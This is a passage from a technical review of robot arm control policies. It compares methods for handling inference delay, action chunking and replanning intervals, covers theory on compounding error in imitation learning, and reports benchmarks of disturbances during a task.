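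A2C2, a method by Sendai and colleagues, does shorten the delay. It adds a small network, called a correction head, that runs at every control step. The head receives the newest observation, the action the VLA planned for this moment, that action's position in the chunk and some of the VLA's internal values. It outputs a correction that the robot adds to the planned action. Agouzoul measured 7.3 milliseconds for one run of the head on an RTX 3090. At 50 steps a second, a moved cup can therefore affect the arm in less than 30 milliseconds if the head doesn't have to wait for the graphics card.

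A fast correction can still be too small or wrong. Sendai and colleagues train the head on demonstrations to learn the difference between the action the VLA planned from an older observation and the action the demonstrator took. If nobody moved a cup during the demonstrations, the training data contains no example of how to correct for a moved cup.

### The methods compared

Agouzoul tested RTC, its training-time variant, VLASH and A2C2 with shared code and base policies. In Kinetix, with chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, A2C2 succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts, while plain asynchronous execution succeeded in under 40 per cent. The training-time variant did better than RTC except at the shortest delays. With 30-action chunks and long delays, RTC was barely better than plain execution.

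The order changed on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, where SmolVLA controlled the arm and executed 50 actions per chunk. The longest delay tested was 20 steps, or 400 milliseconds at 50 steps a second, which is close to SmolVLA's measured delay of 405 milliseconds.

| Method | Success without delay | Success with a 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous | 61% | 10–12% |
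| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time variant, trained for delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

(All values are approximate.)

VLASH's result is an upper bound, because the test gave it the robot's true future position instead of a prediction. Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so the two-point gap between A2C2 and VLASH could easily be due to chance. A2C2's lead of about ten points at delays of 4 to 15 steps is more convincing. Agouzoul kept each delay constant and ran everything in simulation. The LIBERO scores show how much a policy's performance drops when it acts on old images of its own arm. They are little evidence of how it reacts to a disturbance, because objects in LIBERO stay still until the robot touches them.

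Sendai and colleagues' results on one group of LIBERO tasks support this. With 40 actions per chunk and a ten-step delay, the correction head raised the success rate from 64.4 to 84.2 per cent. With 50 actions per chunk and no delay, it still raised the rate from 72.2 to 81.6 per cent.

On a real arm, Chen, Yu and colleagues measured the age of the observation used to choose each action, which is closer to reaction time. The arm had to return a table-tennis ball and grasp a cube from a moving conveyor belt, and each method had 20 attempts at each task.

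| Method | Median age of observation | Table tennis | Conveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 309 ms | 0% | 0% |
| Plain asynchronous | 236 ms | 5% | 20% |
| RTC | 465 ms | 0% | 0% |
| VLASH | 244 ms | 25% | 90% |
| RAVEL | 118 ms | 75% | 95% |

RTC acted on the oldest observations, which Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute to its extra calculations. The time these calculations take varies with the set-up. Black and colleagues measured 21 milliseconds, and Agouzoul measured 65. Chen, Yu and colleagues also chose the settings for every method they compared with their own, so the size of the gap may differ on other systems.

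VLASH and plain asynchronous execution used observations of almost the same age, yet VLASH grasped the cube far more often. Its training pairs an image with the actions from a slightly later moment, so the network can probably learn how far a cube on a steady belt will have moved. That would not help if somebody suddenly pushed the cube aside.

RAVEL shortens the reaction time itself. It keeps a queue of partly refined actions, refines all of them once per control step and releases the finished one. A new observation can therefore affect an action after one refinement step instead of ten, which cut the delay of π0.5 from 273 to 93 milliseconds. A small additional image encoder feeds current images to the part of the network that generates actions, without waiting for the large vision-language model. Unlike RTC, RAVEL requires retraining and changes to the network.

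### Choosing how much of a chunk to execute

Other methods vary the execution interval without changing the inference delay. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the interval using the speed of the predicted motion. Arms tend to slow down before a grasp, a release or a contact, so PACE executes each chunk up to its first clear slow point and then takes a new observation. If there is no such point, it executes all 50 actions.

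On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, PACE succeeded in 64.2 per cent of attempts. The best of the three fixed intervals that Nie and colleagues tested, 25 actions, succeeded in 57.8 per cent. On three real tasks, PACE succeeded in 70.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 50.7 per cent when the robot executed every chunk in full. They tried a fixed interval of five actions on only one real task, where it succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts and PACE in 88 per cent, but PACE needed 85 per cent fewer queries per successful attempt.

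PACE sets the interval between images before a disturbance happens, so a moved cup cannot shorten it. The reaction is faster near a predicted grasp and slower elsewhere. At 50 actions a second and with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the worst-case reaction time for a chunk without a slow point is at least 1.1 seconds. Uneven intervals also lengthen the average wait, because a random disturbance is more likely to fall in a long interval. In one successful run, PACE used intervals of 27, 30, 31, 7 and 43 actions. The next image would come an average of 16.3 actions after a disturbance at a random moment, compared with 13.8 if the five intervals were equal.

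The same limit applies to several related methods. AutoHorizon, from *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), sets the interval from the network's attention weights (a measure of how much one part of its input or output influences another) and shortens it during contact. Adaptive Action Chunking samples several chunks and bases the interval on how much they vary. Both reached about 59 per cent in Nie and colleagues' simulated tests. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) discards the candidate chunks whose opening actions are most sensitive to perturbation, then picks the one it can execute longest. Executing a chunk for longer saves computation but tends to delay the reaction.

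### Switching between chunks

*DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples several chunks from the same observation and uses new observations to choose between them. A small second network, a world model, predicts the state that each chunk should lead to at every step. While the arm moves, the method compares the actual state with these predictions and executes the next action from the chunk whose prediction fits best. The comparison takes under 10 milliseconds, so the arm can switch chunks within about one control step, but only to motions that the policy has already sampled from the old image.

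In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' hardest test, π0.5 had to pick up a can and insert it into a slot while somebody moved the container. Success rose from 10 per cent with one chunk to 65 per cent with five. Part of this gain came from better grasping, since in nine of the failures with one chunk the arm never picked up the can. The researchers had expected the arm to switch between clearly different motions, but most of the corrections they saw were small variations on the same motion.

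Sampling five chunks one after another raised the inference delay from 195 to 635 milliseconds. Each chunk ran for ten actions at 10 hertz, or one second. If the container moves too far for any of the sampled chunks to work, the arm has to wait for a new set. The worst-case response delay therefore rises from about 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, or more if the container moves while the arm is stationary during inference. With 10 to 20 chunks computed on a remote workstation, the inference delay grew to between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds and success fell to between 30 and 40 per cent.

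## Why more frequent replanning can help or harm an imitating policy

Policies trained on demonstrations often don't perform best at the shortest execution interval, even though taking in new images more often lets them react sooner to changes such as a moved cup. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern that recurs across published experiments. Success is low when the policy replans after every action, peaks at some intermediate interval and falls again when the interval gets very long. In one of the paper's own tasks, a two-armed robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. The policy succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts when it replanned after two actions and in 75 per cent when it replanned after eight.

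On a real robot, inference delay and jumps between chunks may account for some of this. But the pattern also appears in simulators that eliminate the delay by pausing while the network computes. Zeng and colleagues add that the pattern is mostly limited to imitation. Policies trained by reinforcement learning and controllers that plan with a model of the plant do best when they replan as often as possible.

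Researchers disagree about why imitating policies go wrong. Some blame the policy's own errors, which frequent replanning feeds back into its input. Others blame the policy's shorter memory, because human demonstrators act partly on what happened earlier, while most policies receive only the last image or two.

### How a policy can destabilise a stable plant

Training compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's in states that the demonstrator visited. When the policy runs on the robot, small errors lead to states outside that set, where the policy has been trained less and makes larger errors. This growth in error is called compounding error.

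When the finger pulls the cup by its handle, the cup's sideways error shrinks by 10 per cent a step on its own (*a* = 0.9). If the demonstrator kept the cup so close to its line that the demonstrations contain almost no corrections, training does little to determine how the policy responds to a larger error. The network might then learn *u* = +0.2*x*, which pushes the cup in the wrong direction. This mistake adds almost nothing to the training loss, because *x* is almost zero in the demonstrations. On the robot, it raises the multiplier from 0.9 to 1.1, so an error that would have shrunk on its own now grows, as it did for the cup pushed from behind.

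The mathematical results on compounding error use incremental stability to describe plants like this cup. Picture two copies of the plant that start in slightly different states and receive slightly different actions. In the version that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use, the plant is incrementally stable if the gap between the copies always satisfies

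$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

with *C* at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. The first term is the effect of the different starting states, which fades by a factor of ρ per step. The second adds up the effects of the different actions, each of which fades at the same rate. For the pulled cup, *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, so a steady 1 mm difference in the actions never separates the two cups by more than 10 mm. A larger *C* allows the gap to grow for a while before it shrinks.

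Whether an arm has this property depends partly on what its policy outputs. If the policy outputs target positions, the spring-and-damper controller pulls both copies of the arm towards the same place and the gap between them closes. Zhang and colleagues rely on this. If the policy outputs relative motions, such as two centimetres to the left, two copies that start one centimetre apart make the same movement and stay one centimetre apart. This is the case ρ = 1, which the definition excludes. The cup is also part of the plant, and a joint controller does nothing to bring it back if it is displaced.

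### A lower bound on imitation error

A better training method cannot always prevent the wrong response. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that imitation can fail badly even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

Their proof uses two candidate plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other plant. In a simplified version, a cup follows either *x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) or *x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*) − *u*(*t*). The expert for the plus sign uses *u* = −0.4*x* and the expert for the minus sign uses *u* = +0.4*x*, so each multiplies *x* by 0.5 at every step. A learner that copies the wrong expert multiplies *x* by 1.3 instead.

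In this simplified version, the learner can avoid instability by doing nothing, which leaves either plant stable, or by working out the sign from a single visible correction in the demonstrations. The actual proof uses two-dimensional systems that rule out both options. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which plant is present, but the expert has to act in them, so a policy that does nothing imitates the expert poorly. Any policy the learner chooses either imitates poorly or destabilises one of the two plants.

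The resulting lower bound compares the error on the robot with the smallest error that any method could achieve on the expert's own states. The ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. The bound holds for any training algorithm, including reinforcement learning from recorded data, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The learner does not know the plant's dynamics and cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more help.
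- The learned policy chooses each action from the current state alone, and its average action varies smoothly with the state.
- Any randomness in the policy's actions is the same in every state.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which imitation fails, but the theorem does not show how often real tasks resemble them.

A policy can avoid the bound by breaking one of its assumptions. A chunked policy breaks one because most of its actions depend on an earlier state. A diffusion policy, which refines random numbers into actions, can break one because its randomness varies with the state. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states also help. In a simulation of one of the hard plants, a conventional network drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved the diffusion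 policy further. Applying no control led to larger errors at first but eventually to smaller errors than every learned policy, because the plant was stable without control.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for plants that are unstable on their own, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it trains.

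### Why executing longer chunks can stop the growth

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows when chunking prevents this growth. It treats a chunk as the actions the policy would take if it replanned at every step on an internal model of the plant. The model may be wrong, as long as the policy would be stable on it.

In the cup example, suppose the model has a multiplier of 0.6 instead of the true 0.9. With the wrong-way response *u* = +0.2*x*, the predicted error and the planned pushes both shrink by 20 per cent a step. For an initial error of 1 mm, the first three pushes are 0.2 mm, 0.16 mm and 0.128 mm. If the robot executes ℓ pushes without a new observation, the true error becomes 3 × 0.9<sup>ℓ</sup> − 2 × 0.8<sup>ℓ</sup> mm.

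| Execution interval | Change in the error over one chunk | Error 24 steps after a 1 mm knock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | × 1.10 | 9.8 mm |
| 4 steps | × 1.15 | 2.3 mm |
| 8 steps | × 0.96 | 0.87 mm |
| 24 steps | × 0.23 | 0.23 mm |

The wrong-way pushes fade during the chunk, which gives the plant time to recover. With chunks of eight steps or more, the error shrinks from one chunk to the next. Chunking limits the damage from bad feedback here, but good feedback would work much better. A policy with *u* = −0.4*x* that replanned at every step would have halved the error at each one.

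The theorem requires an executed chunk length of

$$\ell > \frac{\log(\mathrm{poly}(L, C))}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

where *L* limits how sharply the policy's action can change with the state and poly stands for some polynomial. The deviation from the expert's trajectory, squared and added up over the task, then stays within a constant multiple of the policy's squared error on the demonstrations. The constant does not grow with the length of the task. Only the number of actions the robot executes counts. Predicting a long chunk and using just its first action gives no protection.

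Zhang and colleagues describe the required chunks as short because their length grows only with the logarithm of *L* and *C*. The length is much more sensitive to ρ. The factor 1/log(1/ρ) is about 9.5 steps for ρ = 0.9 and about 99.5 steps for ρ = 0.99, so a plant that recovers slowly may need chunks too long to be practical.

The theorem assumes that the plant is incrementally stable without the policy's feedback, that the expert is deterministic and acts on the current state alone, and that there are no outside disturbances. For unstable plants, Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations.

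One experiment varied chunk length on Tool Hang, a simulated task requiring high-precision insertion. The policies learned from 100 demonstrations. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while changing the number of predicted actions made much less difference. Missing information about the scene can't explain this result, because the policies received the full state of the simulation instead of images.

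### Demonstrators who remember

Zeng and colleagues think compounding error is usually the smaller problem. They argue that long intervals between replans mainly help policies with little memory imitate people who use their memory.

Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for ten steps before grasping a part, and the ten images look the same. In the recorded data, the demonstrator stays idle after the first nine images and moves after the tenth. A policy that receives only the current image cannot determine how long it has waited. If it reproduced these proportions exactly, it would have a one in ten chance of starting to move at each step. It would wait ten steps on average, but more than 30 in about 4 per cent of cases. Zeng and colleagues found that trained policies do worse. Once a policy has repeated a loop, it tends to keep repeating it until time runs out.

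A chunk that begins just before the pause and extends past it reproduces both the wait and the movement that follows. More generally, a policy that replans less often is less likely to replan at an ambiguous moment.

To test this, Zeng and colleagues wrote two programs to demonstrate a simulated furniture task, in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into the table top and screws it in. One program chose each action from the current and previous states, both of which the policy also observed. The other added behaviour that depended on hidden memory. It shifted its waypoints by amounts chosen at the start of each episode, waited up to 16 steps before moving to the next stage and repeated its alignment movements up to three times. Each program supplied 200 demonstrations. The trained policies predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them.

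With the memoryless demonstrator, the policy did best when it replanned after every action, and success mostly fell as the interval between replans grew. Once the demonstrator was given memory, an intermediate interval worked best, as it did with a human demonstrator. The demonstrator programs differed only in this added behaviour, so the result is strong evidence that a demonstrator's memory can make an intermediate interval best.

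The researchers also compared human demonstrators with memoryless ones (programs or networks trained by reinforcement learning) on three other simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, meshing a gear and operating kitchen fittings. Again, intermediate intervals worked best with human data and the shortest intervals worked best with memoryless data. These comparisons isolate the effect of memory less well, because the memoryless demonstrators also differ from people in other ways, such as how consistently they move.

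### Acting on an old observation

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found further evidence that human demonstrators do not act on the current scene alone. They trained a policy to predict 20 actions from one observation, using LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. On demonstrations held back from training, the policy predicted a person's action best from an observation ten steps old. If people acted only on the current scene, the current observation should have predicted their actions at least as well.

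Lazzati and colleagues then ran the same network as a delayed policy, which computed a new action at every step but always from an observation several steps old. On average over the 90 tasks, this matched or beat executing chunks. A fine-tuned π0.5 did equally well either way. At least on these tasks, then, the robot can get the benefit of chunking without carrying out an unbroken sequence of planned actions.

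They attribute part of this benefit to less compounding error, and the cup example shows how that can happen. Suppose each action is the fifth one in a chunk computed four steps earlier. The wrong-way push is then 0.08 times the old error, which is less than the 10 per cent the plant removes by itself at each step, so the error shrinks even though the policy computes a new action at every step.

A policy that acts on delayed observations responds to a moved cup no faster than one that executes actions in chunks. With a ten-step delay, every action is based on an observation that is ten steps old. In a ten-action chunk, the first action is based on a current observation, which is nine steps old by the last action.

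Lazzati and colleagues also found that a chunked policy behaves like a group of policies whose mistakes partly cancel, because it learns to predict the same action from observations of many ages. Neither memory nor compounding error explains this benefit. Choosing the delay between observation and action at random matched the performance of chunking in all their simulated and real tests. In many settings, training an explicit group of delayed policies did better still.

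### More data, corrections and the Tool Hang dispute

If compounding error were the main reason to use long replanning intervals, reducing it should make short intervals more attractive. Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of reducing it on the furniture task.

They first varied the number of demonstrations, since more data covers more of the states a policy might stray into. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the policy still did best with an interval of four actions. With 200 or more, longer intervals no longer did better, and going up to 1,000 changed little. With demonstrations from the other program, extra data only slightly changed how the intervals compared, and intermediate ones remained best.

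They then added corrections with HG-DAgger. They let the trained policy fail, marked the moment when each failed attempt went wrong and had the program demonstrate a recovery from there. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections. The memoryless case shifted slightly towards shorter intervals and the other case showed no clear shift. However, the program with memory also supplied its own corrections, with the same pauses and repeated alignments. The test therefore shows that such corrections don't remove the ambiguity, but it is weaker evidence about how much compounding error remained.

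These results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Tool Hang, where longer intervals helped although the demonstrator was deterministic and memoryless. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. Zhang and colleagues may have used too little training data, which would have increased compounding error. Or, by keeping only the successful attempts, about 70 per cent of the total, they may have made the data look as if it came from a demonstrator with memory.

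The first suggestion is plausible, because Zeng and colleagues' policy performed better with a longer interval when trained on only 100 demonstrations. The second fails if the demonstrator was deterministic and the policy received the full state. Such a demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, so discarding failed attempts changes which states appear in the data but not which action follows each one. Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the Tool Hang experiment with more data, which would have been the direct test.

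### Giving the policy a longer memory

If ambiguity is the problem, a policy that receives more past images should be able to replan more often. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of recent observations given to the policy (the context length) from 2 to 20. With 200 human demonstrations of the furniture task, the best replanning interval was six actions with a context of 2, but one or two actions with a context of 16 or 20. In the three other simulated tasks, the shortest interval also became the best or nearly the best once the context was long enough.

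With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with memory, the best long-context policies succeeded in 93.2 per cent of attempts when replanning after fewer than four actions. The best policy with a context of 2 succeeded in 90.6 per cent when replanning after six. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so the 2.6-point gap could be due to chance. The gain in speed is clearer, since at ten actions a second the time between observations falls from 0.6 seconds to at most 0.3, with no sign of a loss in success.

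The two real tasks were tipping out one pill and sliding a slip of paper into a plastic bag barely larger than the slip. The policies learned from just over 500 demonstrations of each task and sent ten actions a second. Each cell in the table gives the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Context length | Task | Interval of 2 | Interval of 4 | Interval of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pill | 50% | 60% | 75% |
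| 2 | Paper slip | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | Pill | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | Paper slip | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | Pill | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| 12 | Paper slip | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With so few attempts, a comparison between two single cells proves little. For the paper slip, the best long-context policy beat the best short-context policy by just one success. It is more convincing that the effect of the replanning interval reversed with context length in both tasks. Over the two tasks together, a policy with a context of 2 succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts with the shortest interval and 31 with the longest, while a policy with a context of 8 succeeded in 35 with the shortest and 23 with the longest. Shortening the interval from eight to two also cuts the worst-case reaction time by 0.6 seconds.

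Longer memory can also make a policy perform worse, because a policy that receives more images can encounter more combinations that were absent from its training data. In both real tasks, a context of 12 images did worse than one of 8 at the shortest interval. In one simulated version of the T-pushing task, success fell substantially as the context grew. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the sparse graphics made different states look alike and that the policy learned misleading patterns from its history. They also had to choose carefully when to stop training, because in the pill task, using the last saved version of a network instead of an earlier one lowered success by up to 40 per cent.

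### Measuring whether errors grow

Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the plant recovers at the same rate ρ in every state. Goyal tested this assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, including Tool Hang, in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026). The paper is a single-author preprint with no experiments on real robots.

At each chosen state, Goyal added a random error to one action. Where possible, this error matched a trained policy's typical action error in size. Goyal then ran the simulation with and without the error and measured the gap between the two runs at each later step. In the open-loop version, the robot carried out the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop version, the policy replanned at every step, using the same random numbers in both runs so that only the added error could make them differ. Two tasks had no trained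 policy, so the closed-loop results cover the other ten.

Goyal fitted the gap after *j* steps with

$$\log(\text{gap}) \approx \alpha + \lambda j$$

where α reflects the initial size of the gap and λ is the growth rate. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks, and in the simplest case λ is the logarithm of ρ. Goyal counted a state as shrinking or growing only if the fitted gap changed by at least a factor of two over the measured steps and its direction was statistically clear. All other states counted as unresolved.

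Without replanning, few states reliably shrank the error. The choice between fitting over 8 and 24 steps made a large difference to how many states appeared to increase it, as these results for states taken from demonstrations show:

| Task | Shrinking, 24 steps | Growing, 24 steps | Shrinking, 8 steps | Growing, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Tool Hang | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
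| Coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| OpenCabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

The gap typically widened over the first few steps and then levelled off. A fit over 8 steps mostly captures the early rise, while a fit over 24 steps averages that rise with the flat part. Some of the early rise is probably unavoidable, because an arm takes time to carry out a wrong command.

Incremental stability allows the gap to grow early, because the constant *C* can be above 1, but it requires the gap to shrink eventually. Over 24 steps, the gap seldom shrank clearly. A slow recovery could still fall into the unresolved group, since with ρ = 0.98, for example, the gap shrinks by only about 38 per cent over 24 steps. But the median growth rate was slightly positive in every open-loop test, so slow recovery was not the typical case. If the replayed actions were relative motions, one would expect a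 lasting gap, since nothing in them would bring the arm back.

Replanning rarely shrank the error reliably either. In each of the ten tasks, the error counted as shrinking in between 3 and 88 states, compared with hundreds where it did not. There were almost no states where the error grew without replanning and shrank with it. Goyal suggests that ordinary demonstrations teach a policy little about recovery and that training should include deliberate deviations.

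Goyal also reports that replanning often moved a state from growing to unresolved, but this finding is less certain. In six of the ten tasks, the policy's chunks were only eight actions long, so Goyal fitted the open-loop rate over 8 steps and the closed-loop rate over 24. The number of steps strongly affects the result, so the longer fit may account for some of the apparent improvement.

### What follows for the execution interval

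The theorems and the experiments on memory are compatible because they apply under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues assume a memoryless expert, so their theorem does not cover a person who pauses. Zeng and colleagues found little effect of compounding error with 200 or more demonstrations, but many robotics datasets have only 50 to 100 per task. With so few demonstrations, compounding error and the policy's lack of memory are both likely to make longer intervals between replanning work better. Even with more demonstrations, a policy that receives only one or two images will probably still need longer intervals to imitate people.

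Goyal's measurements make it doubtful that a stable plant explains most of chunking's success in practice, because chunked policies work on tasks where few states clearly meet the theorem's main assumption. Memory and the averaging effect that Lazzati and colleagues describe don't depend on that assumption, so they may explain more of the benefit on those tasks.

Shortening the replanning interval of an existing policy to make a robot react faster is therefore risky. The policy receives new observations sooner, but it may not have learned a useful correction, or it may fail to continue its earlier plan. Training it on recoveries and giving it a longer memory address these problems more directly, and the interval needs retuning afterwards.

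The best replanning interval also depends on how often the robot's surroundings change. Zeng and colleagues' simulated tasks contained no deliberate disturbances, and Goyal disturbed only the robot's own actions. An interval that works best in an undisturbed scene may be too long when someone moves an object during the task.

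## How arm policies cope with changes during a task

Most robustness tests for arm policies change the scene before the trial begins, for example by moving the camera or adding clutter. If the cup is in an unfamiliar place from the start, the test measures whether the policy can reach that place at all. A change midway through the task can be harder or easier to handle than the same change at the start. If somebody moves the cup halfway through the reach, the arm is already heading for the old position, some queued actions still lead there, and less time remains. But if the camera slips when the arm is already near the cup, the arm has less left to do.

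*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of the first kind, with 80 simulated household tasks for a two-armed robot. Placing 6 to 15 obstacles in the space the arms would normally move through lowered the success rate of the VLA π0.5 from 70 to 61 per cent. Slight blur and random image shifts of up to five pixels did not lower it. The blur and shifts vary from frame to frame but are present from the first image, so the policy never has to cope with a sudden change.

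### Pairs of trials with the same beginning

The effect of a sudden change is hard to measure because two separate attempts at a task can diverge before the change occurs. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 8,000 pairs of simulated trials. In the first trial of each pair, the policy performs the task undisturbed while the simulator records its actions. The second trial starts from the same state and replays those actions until the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of a chosen object. The simulator then makes one lasting change, and the policy continues from there.

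The tasks come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, two variants of the LIBERO benchmark that alter the scene at the start, so even the undisturbed trials are demanding. Each of the eight events has 1,000 pairs of trials. The table gives the drop in success rate across fourteen policies, in percentage points.

| Event | What changes | Median loss | Range across policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target relocation | The object to pick up moves | 40.7 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
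| Camera shift | Camera position, direction and field of view | 29.4 | gain of 0.9 to loss of 55.9 |
| Sensor noise | Grainy images, partly blacked out | 27.0 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
| Receptacle relocation | The destination moves | 24.8 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Distractor burst | Five irrelevant objects appear | 12.7 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| Obstacle insertion | An object appears near the approach path | 4.4 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
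| Visual theme | Colours change | 2.6 | 0 to 24.4 |
| Illumination | Lighting changes | 0.6 | gain of 0.7 to loss of 7.6 |

Across all events, each policy's success rate fell by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. Of the trials that each policy completed undisturbed, between 20.8 and 56.1 per cent failed when the event occurred. These two measures can rank policies very differently. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but it completed only 26.1 per cent of the undisturbed trials, and more than half of those failed when the event occurred. MolmoAct2 fell from 80.3 to 66.9 per cent, the highest success rate after a change, and still completed about four fifths of the trials it had completed undisturbed.

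The share of broken successes somewhat overstates the harm, because almost any interference can change the outcome of a borderline attempt in either direction. When the camera shifted, the policy HiMem-WAM failed 66 trials that it had completed undisturbed, and completed 67 that it had failed. The net loss in percentage points accounts for such reversals, but it slightly understates the harm because it includes trials in which the gripper never came near enough to the object to trigger the event.

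Five of the fourteen policies are world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as actions. They showed no advantage over the VLAs in coping with changes, although a model that predicts images might be expected to do better when the scene departs from its prediction. VLAs had the three highest success rates after a change, and the two kinds were mixed in the rest of the ranking. The policies also differ in size, training data and execution interval, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of prediction.

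The size of each loss depends on how large a change the researchers chose. Every event has two fixed settings, and π0.5's success after a camera shift differed by 35.6 points between them, although the two settings also used different tasks. The size of the change probably explains most of the apparent conflict with *RoboPRO*, where visual changes did no harm, because its five-pixel shift is much milder than moving and turning the camera.

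Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not record collisions, so the small drop in success with an inserted obstacle does not show that policies steer around obstacles. An arm that knocks the obstacle over and then completes the task counts as a success. Li and colleagues did record collisions, counting any push that moved a bystander object by more than a centimetre or turned it by more than 0.1 radians, and any sustained contact with furniture above 10 newtons. Clutter raised π0.5's collision rate from 12 to 32 per cent of trials. About a fifth of its successful trials in clutter included a collision.

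### A camera that moves before or during the reach

To separate the effect of a new viewpoint from the effect of when the camera moved, Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran the 1,000 camera trials with three policies and added a condition in which the camera had moved before the first image.

| Policy | Camera stays still | Moved before the start | Moves during the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
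| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

For X-VLA and π0.5, most of the difficulty comes from the viewpoint itself. Starting in the familiar view helped all three policies, apparently because the arm had already covered part of the distance. X-VLA completed 106 trials both when the camera stayed still and when it moved midway, but failed the same trials when the camera had moved beforehand. In 74 of those failures, the arm never came within 18 centimetres of the object. The advantage remained when the camera moved only a quarter as far, with X-VLA succeeding in 36.0 per cent of trials when the camera moved beforehand and 51.7 per cent when it moved during the reach.

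Together, the three policies completed 1,127 trials both with a still camera and with one that had moved beforehand, but they failed 84 of these when the camera moved midway. In 13 of the 84, the policy had no old actions left in its queue, so outdated actions cannot explain all the failures. Some trials may have been so borderline that any interference would have made the policy fail.

There is no matching experiment for target relocation, the most damaging event. A policy may fail because it cannot redirect a reach, or because it could never reach the new position at all. LIBERO-PRO gives some reason to suspect the second. When that benchmark changed object positions from the start, SmolVLA succeeded in 0.4 per cent of undisturbed attempts. However, SmolVLA was the weakest policy tested, and the question remains open for the stronger ones. More varied object positions in the training data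 would address the second problem but perhaps not the first.

### Taking new images more often

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested whether an execution interval that works well in a still scene is too long when something changes. On 800 of their pairs, they varied the number of actions that four policies executed before taking a new image. Each cell gives the success rate without and with the event, in per cent.

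| Policy | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | 12 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 21.9 / 10.8 | 40.0 / 19.0 | 52.4 / 29.5 | 57.6 / 34.6 | 60.4 / 39.2 |
| π0.5 | 74.1 / 61.1 | 77.2 / 64.1 | 80.0 / 67.2 | – | – |
| GR00T N1.7 | 61.2 / 41.9 | 66.2 / 48.2 | 69.2 / 51.4 | 65.5 / 53.2 | 66.1 / 50.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 38.2 / 18.2 | 47.4 / 25.0 | 47.6 / 28.0 | 46.8 / 26.4 | 43.9 / 25.9 |

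The event lowered success rates by 11.1 to 23.0 points at every setting. The drop was smallest for X-VLA at an interval of two actions, where the policy already failed so often that its success rate had little room to fall. With the event, no policy did best at its shortest interval. GR00T N1.7's best interval was slightly longer with the event than without it, but that difference is small enough to be chance. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, the length of the predicted chunk changed with the interval, so their columns do not isolate the effect of fresh images.

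A likely reason is that each event happens only once. At their usual settings, the six policies with step-by-step records executed an average of 2.0 to 7.5 outdated actions before the next image. If the cup then stays still, the arm can usually recover from that delay, provided the policy then produces the right actions.

When the scene keeps moving, the arm gets no such pause. Vaaler, Job and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control*, simulated a task in which a policy pushes two blocks into drifting goal zones. A policy that replanned at every step averaged an overlap of 0.31 with the zones, compared with 0.21 when the same kind of policy executed eight actions at a time. Both scores are poor, but replanning more often helped here, the reverse of the result for X-VLA and π0.5 with one-off changes. How often a policy should replan therefore depends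 on whether the robot should expect occasional or constant changes. DynamicVLA and DOMINO, two other projects from 2026, also focus on objects in continuous motion.

### Repairing a corrupted image

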